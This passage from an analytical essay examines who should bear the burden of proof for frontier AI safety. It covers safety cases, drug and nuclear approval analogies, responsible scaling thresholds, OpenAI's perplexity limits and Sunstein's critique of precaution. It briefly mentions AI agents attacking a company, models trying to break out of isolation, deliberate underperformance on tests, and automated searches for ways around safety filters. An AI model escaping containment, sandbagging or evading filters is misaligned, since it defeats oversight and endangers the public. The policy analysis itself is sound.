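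Numerical limits came later. Wasil and colleagues cite a requirement for reactor designs to show that core damage would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Like their own categories, this limit applies to an outcome, whatever causes it. The early regulators had worried mainly about a large pipe breaking, but a 1975 study found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. In 1979, a stuck valve and confused operators caused the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, where the containment building held in most of the radioactive material.

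By contrast, when the United States began to certify commercial aircraft in 1926, pilots had been crashing planes for more than twenty years. Regulators could base their standards on a long list of known failures and extend it after each new accident. A manufacturer has to show that its design meets the standards, and the regulator writes special conditions for any novel feature that the standards do not cover.

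Special conditions look like the closest model for AI, since every frontier model is novel in some way, but they can fail even when everyone has spotted the novelty. In 2007, the Federal Aviation Administration wrote special conditions for the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787. Boeing estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. It happened twice in January 2013, before the fleet had flown 100,000 hours, so the real rate seems to have been at least 200 times the estimate. Battery fires were a known hazard, so the mistake was in one of the p terms (the bounds on the listed hazards), not in u.

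None of these fields began with a complete list of hazards, and AI developers can carry the burden of proof without one too. But drug regulators could confine the harm to a trial, nuclear engineers knew what they had to contain, and aircraft inspectors had decades of wreckage to study. Frontier AI developers have only weak versions of these advantages. They can isolate a model during training, but a capable model may try to break out, and the harm it might do has no single physical source to enclose.

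### Where approval rules fit AI badly

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison with drug regulation in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as rules that require a company to carry out certain tests and then obtain a licence that depends at least partly on the results. They give four reasons against applying the drug model to frontier AI in a simple way.

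An AI product is hard to define. A drug is a fixed molecule, but a developer can retrain a model after approval, and users can connect it to new tools. The harms are so uncertain that nobody can give them reliable probabilities. They can also spread beyond the users, whereas most medicines harm only the people who take them. And one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell it.

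When hazards are unidentified, deep uncertainty is the most serious of these problems. An agency can broaden its definition of a product or license several companies at once, but it can't compare a risk with a limit if nobody can estimate the risk. Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work. They expect regulators to learn from other kinds of AI regulation, and think better tests could help overcome some of the difficulties.

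*Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable, and argues for seriously considering approval regulation despite the challenges. But it recommends seven preparatory steps for governments to take before they apply such rules to frontier models, three of them urgent. It also notes that the FDA had authorised more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024. Those devices have a stated medical purpose, so reviewers know what to test. The approach seems to transfer best to models with a narrow use and worst to a general chatbot or an agent that can write and run its own code.

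An approval rule for AI would also have to specify which step needs approval. Buhl and colleagues think developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and they count training and fine-tuning as development. A developer can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, so a rule that applied only to public release would leave the same gap that let an unapproved drug reach 20,000 people.

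### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI adopted part of this view for its own training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) says that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face that July, and in August OpenAI put its largest planned run on hold until it had "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

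In *OpenAI Issues Safety Guidelines for AI Training* (2026), Bu Shuqing, writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The training team writes a document about how it will train the model against bad behaviour, isolate it, and monitor it live. A member of another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent, to which the training team must respond. The document next goes to senior leaders, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run.

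Some rules also apply after approval. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the argument, such as a security flaw, the company must activate a plan to pause all affected runs. The senior leader in charge of a run is accountable for its safety case, and this counts in performance reviews.

The dissent is most relevant to unidentified hazards because it assigns someone to look for what the training team missed. The guidelines also have a heading for the completeness of the residual risk, which suggests that OpenAI has noticed the problem. Mowshowitz still worries that the method works by listing risks. He thinks the full set of measures is well worth adopting, but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

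OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" will make it hard for them to be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Supporters of a pause likewise say that a more capable model can fail in ways that earlier ones did not. OpenAI concluded that it should write the best document it can and improve on it, but the pause advocate Joe Collman would presumably conclude that the training run should wait.

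The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) points out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, extended the principle to those later stages. A model starts in research, where it runs in isolated environments with no live internet access. It may then move to internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work, and finally to external deployment. It needs a safety review before advancing to the next stage. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access.

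Staged reviews make the burden of proof easier to meet. At the research stage, the company can rely mainly on isolation and monitoring, and it does not yet have to show that the model would behave well when millions of people use it. It can also use evidence from one stage to support its case at the next, much as a drug company tests a few volunteers before it tests thousands of patients.

### Can a company hold itself to the burden?

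OpenAI writes the argument, commissions the dissent and decides whether both are good enough. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them, but no outsider has to accept a safety case before a run continues. This meets half of Wasil and colleagues' standard for an affirmative safety case, because OpenAI has accepted the burden of producing evidence but has not given anyone else the power to find it inadequate.

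Anthropic took on a similar duty earlier. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes its commitment to develop an "affirmative case" about models that pursue misaligned goals. The company would identify "the most immediate and relevant risks" and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. This commitment covers identified risks (the p terms) but not unknown ones (u).

Internal dissent is also less useful when employees don't feel free to write it candidly. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni (2026), in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, told the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for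 raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, 2026). Even if OpenAI's account is correct, employees who believe that dissent is risky will probably write milder dissents.

Outside assessors might help. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced on 16 November that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine the company's models and safeguards from inside. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes some of the terms. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate claims such as "Training did not incentivize subversion". OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

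These assessors can embarrass OpenAI, but the terms that Mowshowitz quotes don't let them stop a run. He also argues that the arrangement falls short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give independent evaluators the same access as employees.

### Where the law puts the burden

No major law requires a developer to prove to a public authority that a frontier model is safe before training or releasing it. The main rules in Europe and the United States rely on disclosure, audits or the developer's own assessment.

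| Rule | What the developer has to do | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the most powerful general-purpose models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, and report serious incidents | Assessment, which regulators can enforce afterwards |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Explain to the EU's AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable, normally before release | Prior justification without prior approval |
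| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and report serious incidents | Disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Disclosure |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Maintain internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor | Audit |

The European code of practice comes closest to an affirmative safety case. A company that signs it promises to go ahead with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable, and has to give its reasons to the AI Office. Every signatory must assess four risks named in the code, including loss of control, and look for others. But the company decides whether the risks are acceptable, and it can go ahead without waiting for the AI Office to agree. If European regulators want to restrict a model that is already on the market, they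 have to make the case for doing so.

California's law mostly holds developers to their own promises. A large developer must publish its framework and can face a fine for not following it, but the state does not decide how much risk the framework may allow. New York came closer to setting such a limit. The bill its legislature first passed in 2025 would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that made the law much more like California's. Even under the original bill, the state would probably have had to show that a risk was unreasonable.

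President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor can check whether a company follows its procedures, but the company can pass the audit without proof of safety unless those procedures require it.

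Companies can do more than the law requires. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out how the company meets the Californian and European rules, and applies mainly to models the company has deployed externally. When it published the framework, OpenAI said that some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements. The September guidelines, which apply during training, seem to be an example. But a company can withdraw a voluntary practice when it becomes expensive, which is one reason to want a law.

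Without such a law, people who want to stop a developer have to go to court and bear the burden of proof themselves. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until it has guardrails approved by a third party. Mowshowitz quotes the filing as arguing that OpenAI admits to providing a service it doesn't fully understand. Uthmeier is asking for something like an affirmative safety case, but he first has to persuade a judge.

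### Is a proof requirement a ban?

Critics can object that nobody can prove a negative. A developer that has to prove a model contains no unknown dangers will never finish, so the requirement amounts to a ban.

Requiring literal proof of safety would amount to a ban, but regulators do not use "proof" in that sense. The 1962 drug law requires "substantial evidence", and the FDA approves many drugs that it knows will seriously harm a few patients. Nuclear regulators accept a small chance of core damage. Wasil and colleagues likewise ask for risk below a limit, which allows some risk to remain. Whether a rule amounts to a ban depends on the limit and the standard of proof.

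A stronger version of the objection is that requiring proof of safety could amount to a pause. Suppose the tightest bound anyone can honestly give on u for the next model is 1 in 100. A limit of 1 in 100,000 would then block that model, and probably its successors, until the science improved. Supporters of affirmative safety could reply that the pause would end for any developer that produced the evidence, without governments having to agree on a date or a general condition. A developer might also still get approval for a model only slightly more capable than a well-understood one, or for a research run with no route to the internet, because it would have less to prove.

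A regulator in this position would face pressure to lower the standard. It could accept a confident expert opinion in place of a bound, or treat a thorough search as proof that nothing remained to find. The developer would still have the burden of proof on paper, but could meet it easily. This seems at least as likely as an accidental ban, because refusing a licence would cost a large company billions, while granting a bad one might have no visible effect for years.

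### Will companies manage it in time?

In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (January 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, accepts that strong safety cases would be valuable but doubts that companies will make them. He defines a high-assurance case as a thorough, auditable argument that the existential risk from a company's AI is very low. He expects the necessary research to be unfinished if AI that outperforms top human experts arrives within a few years. Companies would then have to slow down a great deal to make the case, and he does not expect them to do that while they have competitors.

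OpenAI's conduct in 2026 supports what he said about the research. Twenty months after he wrote, OpenAI, a leading developer, was calling safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework for them. The evidence for his prediction about slowing down is weaker. OpenAI did hold back training runs and a finished model, and it says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its new requirements slow its releases. But these delays followed serious incidents and lasted until OpenAI was satisfied, a much lower bar than high assurance.

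Greenblatt is predicting what companies will do voluntarily, so the argument is partly one for a law. If every developer in a country had to meet the same requirement, none of them would lose ground to a domestic rival by complying. They could still lose ground to foreign rivals, and they would still lack a method of bounding u, though a law could make them wait until one exists.

If he is right, a strict requirement may also draw effort away from easier improvements. A company that cannot get its risk down to 1 in 100,000 might still cut it from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100 with better isolation and monitoring, but it would get no credit under a rule that requires the stricter standard. Supporters could answer by proposing limits that tighten as methods improve. The nuclear industry developed roughly this way, but the first numerical safety goals for American reactors came almost thirty years after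 the law that required licences. By contrast, Bu reports that OpenAI expected to revise its guidelines within weeks.

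## The case for scaling until specified warning signs appear

This position is the closest of the four to industry practice, because several leading companies have adopted threshold frameworks since 2023. A developer that follows such a framework does not have to prove each step safe beforehand, but it must respond when a test shows that a model has become dangerous in a specified way.

### How a threshold works

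The developer names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. It sets the capability threshold at which its existing safeguards would become inadequate, and designs tests that should detect when a model is getting close, before it reaches that threshold. It repeats the tests as its models improve. Once a model reaches the threshold, the developer must add specified safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers or better protection against theft of its weights. If those safeguards are not ready, it stops scaling until they are.

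The tests have to show what a model can do at its best. An evaluator who helped draft Anthropic's original procedure said that a model should count as passing a task even if it succeeded only one time in ten. Testers were also supposed to spend about $1,000 on computing for each task and train the model on similar tasks first.

The last step, stopping, can be weaker than it sounds. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, which rated each model's risk after safeguards, the company could release a model rated "medium" and keep developing one rated "high". A "critical" rating ruled out further development, except for work that made models safer. Collman and colleagues object that OpenAI had described its standard training method as its main approach to alignment, so it was unclear which work the exception didn't cover.

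| Situation | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Named danger, test negative | Continues |
| Named danger, test positive, safeguards ready | Continues with the safeguards |
| Named danger, test positive, safeguards missing | Stops |
| Danger nobody has named | Has no test to run, so continues |

In the last row, the developer continues whether the unidentified hazard is trivial or catastrophic. A framework can put the burden of proof on the developer for the dangers it lists but leave it on critics for all others. Under Anthropic's March 2025 policy, for example, the company had to make an affirmative case that a model was still well short of each listed threshold, but a critic worried about some other danger would first have had to identify it.

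If dangerous capabilities improve together, as Evan Hubinger argued, a model with an unlisted danger might still trigger a warning sign meant for a listed one. The developer would then add only the safeguards meant for the listed danger.

### A compromise with people who would not stop

Two of the best-known advocates of these policies would have preferred a pause if the whole world had agreed to one. Paul Christiano wrote in 2023 that the safest course in an ideal world was probably to pause immediately until developers were better prepared. Holden Karnofsky, who disclosed his marriage to Anthropic's president, said that the world would pause if it were up to him. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90% if developers soon built sufficiently advanced AI on the current path.

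Karnofsky and others supported thresholds because they did not expect the world to agree to a pause. Karnofsky feared that a campaign for a pause would produce a partial one, in which the more cautious developers dropped out while researchers moved to other countries or companies exploited loopholes. Even people who thought the dangers were remote could accept thresholds, which would not restrict development until the dangers appeared. They could also agree that certain test results would justify a pause without ruling out other reasons for one, so others could add conditions later.

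Hubinger similarly argued that companies may accept strict conditions on models that do not exist yet, because they give up future profits more readily than present ones. Governments can then turn the voluntary rules into law, which he thought they do well when 80% of an industry has signed up and the other 20% is racing ahead. He also cited research on American presidents suggesting that early political successes build influence for later ones. He thought developers could already test reliably for dangerous capabilities if they did the engineering carefully, though nobody could yet test whether a highly capable model was safe.

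Christiano valued concrete commitments partly because critics could examine them. He also expected a good policy to force a halt if safeguards fell behind, and wanted developers to plan for it. He did not think voluntary policies were enough, and said a sufficiently competent state would already have been regulating.

This is a strong argument against campaigning for a pause that nobody will adopt. But it is mostly about politics, and it doesn't imply that u, the risk from unidentified hazards, is small. Someone could accept the whole argument and still think the developer is taking an unacceptable risk.

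Karnofsky (2025) later pointed out in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that AI no longer has stable limitations, so many risks that nobody can observe today might soon matter. If developers wait until researchers understand these risks rigorously, he argued, the risk of catastrophe could already be too high. That supports writing thresholds before the dangers arrive, although it also suggests that the list of thresholds will soon be out of date.

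### Could thresholds cut the risk tenfold?

Christiano estimated that a very good policy, implemented effectively, might cut risk by a factor of ten. He expected signs of dangerous capabilities to appear before a catastrophe, and developers to either manage the danger or pause. His estimate assumed international regulation rather than a few companies keeping their promises. He thought a lot of risk would remain even then, and that people could reasonably object to calling a private company "responsible" if it created a 1% risk of extinction.

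One commenter found the estimate wildly optimistic. He expected even excellent tests to produce a pause of a few years at most, which might not be long enough to make superhuman AI safe. Christiano answered that a halted ten-trillion-dollar industry would put far more effort than usual into solving the problem. He said that the standards only had to return "unsafe" in more than 90% of the cases where a system was unsafe, and did not have to classify every system correctly. By the end of the exchange the commenter was somewhat more hopeful, but he still guessed a reduction of only about 1.25 times.

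Hazards that trigger no test count against the remaining 10%. Let s be the share of the original risk that comes from such hazards, and suppose the policy divides the rest of the risk by k. The share of the original risk that remains is:

s + (1 − s) / k

| Share of risk that triggers nothing (s) | Total reduction if the policy cuts the rest tenfold | Total reduction if it eliminates the rest |
|---|---|---|
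| 0% | 10 times | complete |
| 5% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 25% | 3.1 times | 4 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |

If a quarter of the risk comes from hazards that trigger none of the listed warning signs, even a policy that eliminates all the other risk reduces the total only fourfold. A tenfold reduction is impossible if that share exceeds 10%. Hazards that trigger a listed warning sign by accident don't count towards the share if the response also contains them, so the share could be small even when the list is short.

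Christiano had elsewhere put a 15% chance on people "messing it up in some other way" during a period of rapid technological change, for example by creating a permanent dystopia. Another commenter asked him whether a very good policy would cut that risk tenfold too, and complained that nobody discussing these policies mentioned unknown unknowns. Christiano replied that he did not think a scaling policy could address such risks, and that few AI policies would. So his tenfold estimate seems to cover only the kinds of danger that thresholds are designed for.

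### Clauses for dangers nobody has named

Three companies wrote about the limits of their lists. In 2023, OpenAI promised to keep looking for "currently unknown categories of catastrophic risk as they emerge". Collman and colleagues welcomed this acknowledgement, which several other frameworks lacked, but thought the promise would protect people too late. A scorpion can kill an explorer who has never heard of scorpions, so a developer needs some protection before it identifies the danger. They also doubted that OpenAI would notice a new capability in time, because it planned to repeat its tests whenever effective computing power more than doubled, and nobody knew whether a smaller increase could produce a dangerous jump in capability.

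Anthropic's 2025 policy went further by requiring the company to make a completeness claim, a "compelling case" that no untested threat model carried substantial risk. Collman and colleagues regard the policy's omission of highly persuasive AI as an obvious counterexample. Anthropic could have justified the omission by arguing that the risk from persuasion was below some figure, but not by saying that it did not understand the subject. This seems right, though the fault was in how Anthropic applied the clause, not in the clause itself.

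Google DeepMind derived the thresholds in its February 2025 framework from the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. For each path, it looked for the minimal set of capabilities that a model would need. Collman and colleagues reply that there may be no such set. A model might help create a pathogen because it has unusual practical knowledge of biology, can learn almost any skill, or plans and delegates well over long periods. Testers who had identified this hazard but checked only for the first of these capabilities could miss a model that relied on the third.

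Siméon Campos, who has worked on AI standards, thought the approach itself was mistaken. He argued that a developer should first decide how much risk is acceptable, such as a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity, and then work out which capabilities would exceed it. Responsible scaling policies start from capabilities instead. Campos gave the example of a threshold based on what most people with a life sciences degree could do with a model's help. He asked whether it would be acceptable if only 10% of them could build a bioweapon, a question nobody could answer without a limit on risk.

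He also criticized the lack of a systematic method for finding hazards, and pointed out that nuclear accidents often surprise the engineers. At Chernobyl, they had not thought the accident possible. His sharpest criticism was of what he called the white knight clause, which lets a developer keep scaling if less careful rivals would otherwise get ahead. He thought the clause made the commitment worthless, because every company believes it is one of the careful ones. Anthropic's first policy contained only a weak version of the clause.

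### What became of the promise to stop

According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. An unidentified hazard cannot meet these criteria, because nobody can measure it. Three categories met them: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI classed five more, including long-range autonomy and models that deliberately underperform on tests, as research categories while it worked out how to test for them. It removed persuasion from the framework.

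Models with "high" capability in a category OpenAI tracks need safeguards before release, and those with "critical" capability also need them during development. The definition of "critical" covers unprecedented new pathways to severe harm, which leaves some room for surprises within a tracked category. The staged reviews OpenAI announced in November 2026 are broader because they do not depend on a model reaching either level.

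According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. By March 2025, the company had removed a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection. In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped the automatic pause.

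One of Anthropic's reasons was that the thresholds had not worked as clear lines. According to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), some models came close to a threshold, but no one could establish whether they had crossed it. In biology, the tests could neither rule out a high risk nor demonstrate one. This is a serious problem for the whole approach, because biological risk had been on the list from the start and the company had studied it for more than two years.

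The other main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, argued that if the company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* (The Indian Express) reports that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Campos had warned of this reasoning in 2023.

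The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It requires regular risk reports, some of which outside experts will review, and a roadmap of safety goals. One goal, listed in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to build an automated system that could find ways around the company's filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the same main parts.

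In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz credited Anthropic with announcing the change openly but thought it had broken promises that people had relied on. He reports that Karnofsky, who had since joined Anthropic, advocated the change and now thinks specific commitments were a mistake. In a second post, Mowshowitz describes the policy as a plan that Anthropic can alter at any time. Major advances in capability go to senior executives, the board and the trust that oversees the company, any of whom can object, but no particular test result requires them to stop.

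Christiano's argument about concreteness still has some force, because critics can compare Anthropic's conduct with its plans. But his tenfold estimate also depended on developers pausing when safeguards proved inadequate, and the new policy makes pausing a matter of judgement. Anthropic can still choose to wait. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), it delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks in late 2026 and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

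The new reports address unidentified hazards more directly than a list of thresholds does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's threat modelling for misaligned AI is sufficient and that its models are very unlikely to have pervasive, severe misalignment that nobody has detected. It also concedes that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Anthropic has therefore moved closer to arguing about u, but it has given up the rule that would have required it to stop if the argument failed.

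### Limits based on perplexity

On 22 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a trigger that does not require anyone to name a danger. Developers would agree on common limits based on how well their models predict text, along with other measurements. They would not exceed a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone, such as developing a successor to reading a model's written reasoning.

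Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, a word or part of a word. Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. The geometric mean of the two is 1/4, so its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing each time among four equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the logarithm, which for N tokens is:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(correct next token)

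Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on its internal code, which the models had not seen in training. Lower scores are better. The probabilities in the table assume natural logarithms, the usual choice.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
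| below 0.8 | over 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected next) | about 50% | Unknown |

Small improvements in the score accompanied large changes in what the models could do, and Pachocki, a leading developer's chief scientist, says it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear where. He expects further transformative abilities in the next range but does not know what they will be, and adds that "we may not be testing for them today". On his account, a list of tests may miss what matters most about the next models.

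He concedes four weaknesses. Companies use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It does not reflect improvements made after the initial training, including step-by-step reasoning, which made models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest possible score. If it were 0.6, a fall from 0.99 to 0.89 would remove about a quarter of the avoidable error, while a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half. Evenly spaced limits would then allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

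The third weakness looks the most serious. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although the models are almost three years apart. A perplexity limit would hardly have registered the arrival of reasoning models. He still thinks the measure is useful, as does Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation organisation METR, who called it a natural basis for limits.

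Comparisons between companies may be easier to fix. Microsoft reported a score of 0.819 for one of its own models, using OpenAI's test data and the same way of dividing text into tokens. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring error per byte when companies divide text differently. But most companies do not have OpenAI's data, and InfoCom reports that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also cites Google DeepMind researchers, who caution that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

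### OpenAI's statement of 30 November

Eight days later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on the essay in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and said these limits could rise as safety methods improved. They also proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. To pass the first, a developer would mainly have to show that it could monitor the model reliably.

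This combines two of the four positions. Between thresholds, a developer could continue without proving anything, but at each threshold it would have to make something like an affirmative safety case. The statement does not specify who would accept that case, and InfoCom notes that it leaves enforcement and the role of governments open. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki had not suggested where the first limit should be or when it should apply. According to Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*, Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

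The statement appeared hours after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back "when something looks wrong". Holding a model back on that basis helps only if developers can see a problem, whereas a limit on general capability could stop them even when no problem was visible.

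### Does a general limit catch more than a list?

A general limit should catch more of the hazards that come simply from a model's greater intelligence. If a model that predicted text better also had a dangerous ability nobody had imagined, a list of tests wouldn't cover it, but the limit might already have stopped the developer. Developers can also usually forecast a model's perplexity from smaller training runs, so they could apply the limit before building the model, while tests of dangerous abilities generally can't be run until the model exists.

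How much protection the limit provides depends on where it is set. Since nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which score, an unidentified hazard might appear just before the limit. A limit at the current frontier would work like a pause that lasted until monitoring improved. If the limit were far beyond the frontier, developers would go on as they do now until they reached it. Christiano suggested a more gradual approach in 2023, in which governments would restrict how fast the effective computing power used in training could grow, partly to reduce the risk of surprises.

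A general limit misses hazards that don't affect what it measures. A developer could create a new danger without changing perplexity by giving a model more practice at a task, connecting it to new tools or running thousands of copies together. A list of specific warning signs can do better here, because a test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack will detect that ability however the model acquired it. Neither approach would catch an unforeseen problem in how millions of people use a model that has already passed.

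A case for passing the limit needs more than good monitoring, because a developer could demonstrate excellent monitoring and still have no bound on u. Monitoring would help with many hazards nobody had listed, because a person reading a model's reasoning may notice a strange plan without having predicted it. It would help less if the model's behaviour looked innocent, or if the harm came from what users did with its answers.

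The two methods therefore cover different gaps, and a developer could use both. However, companies that agreed to limit perplexity would have a reason to put more effort into the kinds of training that perplexity does not measure, and the developer would have to watch for this.

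## The case for leaving the burden on those who would restrict

Under a threshold framework, a developer carries on if the only danger is one nobody has named. Supporters of the fourth position think this is right, and want anyone who would stop a developer to produce evidence of a particular danger first. They don't have to claim that u, the risk from unidentified hazards, is zero, because they can argue that restrictions have unidentified hazards too.

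### Waiting has unlisted hazards too

The classic version of this argument, applied to health and environmental rules, is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). It criticises the strong form of the principle, under which regulators must act against any scientifically plausible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Sunstein's main objection is that this rule gives no guidance, because every option, including doing nothing, creates a risk of the kind the rule prohibits.

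A regulator that demands long trials protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good drugs from people who need them. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Strict limits on arsenic in drinking water could make local water systems so expensive that people dig private wells, whose water may contain far more arsenic. In each case, a regulator could describe either restricting or not restricting as the cautious choice.

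The same problem arises if the company in the five-hazard model delays releasing its AI system for a year because nobody can bound u. Some harms from waiting are easy to name, such as delayed treatments, or a hospital that criminals shut down through a software flaw the system would have found first. Others are unidentified, such as an unexpected new disease that the system would have helped to contain. A rule against any choice with unbounded, unidentified hazards would therefore forbid both the release and the delay.

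Sunstein thinks people overlook this partly because they mind losses more than missed gains, so deaths caused by a new technology seem worse than deaths it would have prevented. People also tend to trust nature more than new inventions and to ignore the side effects of regulation.

He accepts that caution can be reasonable even when harm is unlikely. Most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average. A pause differs from this kind of insurance because a premium is a known sum of money, while the harms of a pause include risks to life that nobody has measured.

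Sunstein does not object to the weak form of the principle. He would match the response to the evidence, so that weak evidence of harm might justify research, stronger evidence might justify disclosure, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. By this standard, u alone would probably justify research and little else. The European Commission's guidelines of 2000, which he considers generally sensible, apply only after someone has identified potentially negative effects, so they do not cover a hazard that nobody has thought of.

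Supporters of stopping can reply that the risks of stopping and of continuing differ in size, and in whether people could recover from them. If a year's delay would cause a million deaths, a 1 in 8,000 chance of extinction would mean as many expected deaths, even without counting future generations. A delay that reduced the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000 would therefore save lives on balance.

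This reply avoids the paralysis, but it requires at least a rough estimate of how much the delay would reduce the risk. It also assumes that waiting could not itself lead to an irreversible disaster, such as an engineered pandemic that better AI would have stopped. *AI is not normal technology* similarly treats AI's difference from earlier inventions as a reason not to slow defensive uses while adversaries improve their attacks. Sunstein's objection is therefore strong against a rule that counts only the risks of acting, but weaker against one that applies only to irreversible catastrophes and weighs the risks of acting against those of waiting.

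### Can a government act on a guess?

Comparing both sides requires an estimate of the risk, and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no existing estimate is good enough. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they describe three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

One way to estimate the probability of human extinction from AI is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but there have been none. Another is to use a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts, but nobody has an equivalent theory of technological progress and politics. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates based on it "feelings dressed up as numbers".

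These judgements vary widely. In a forecasting tournament that began in 2022, AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterwards, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

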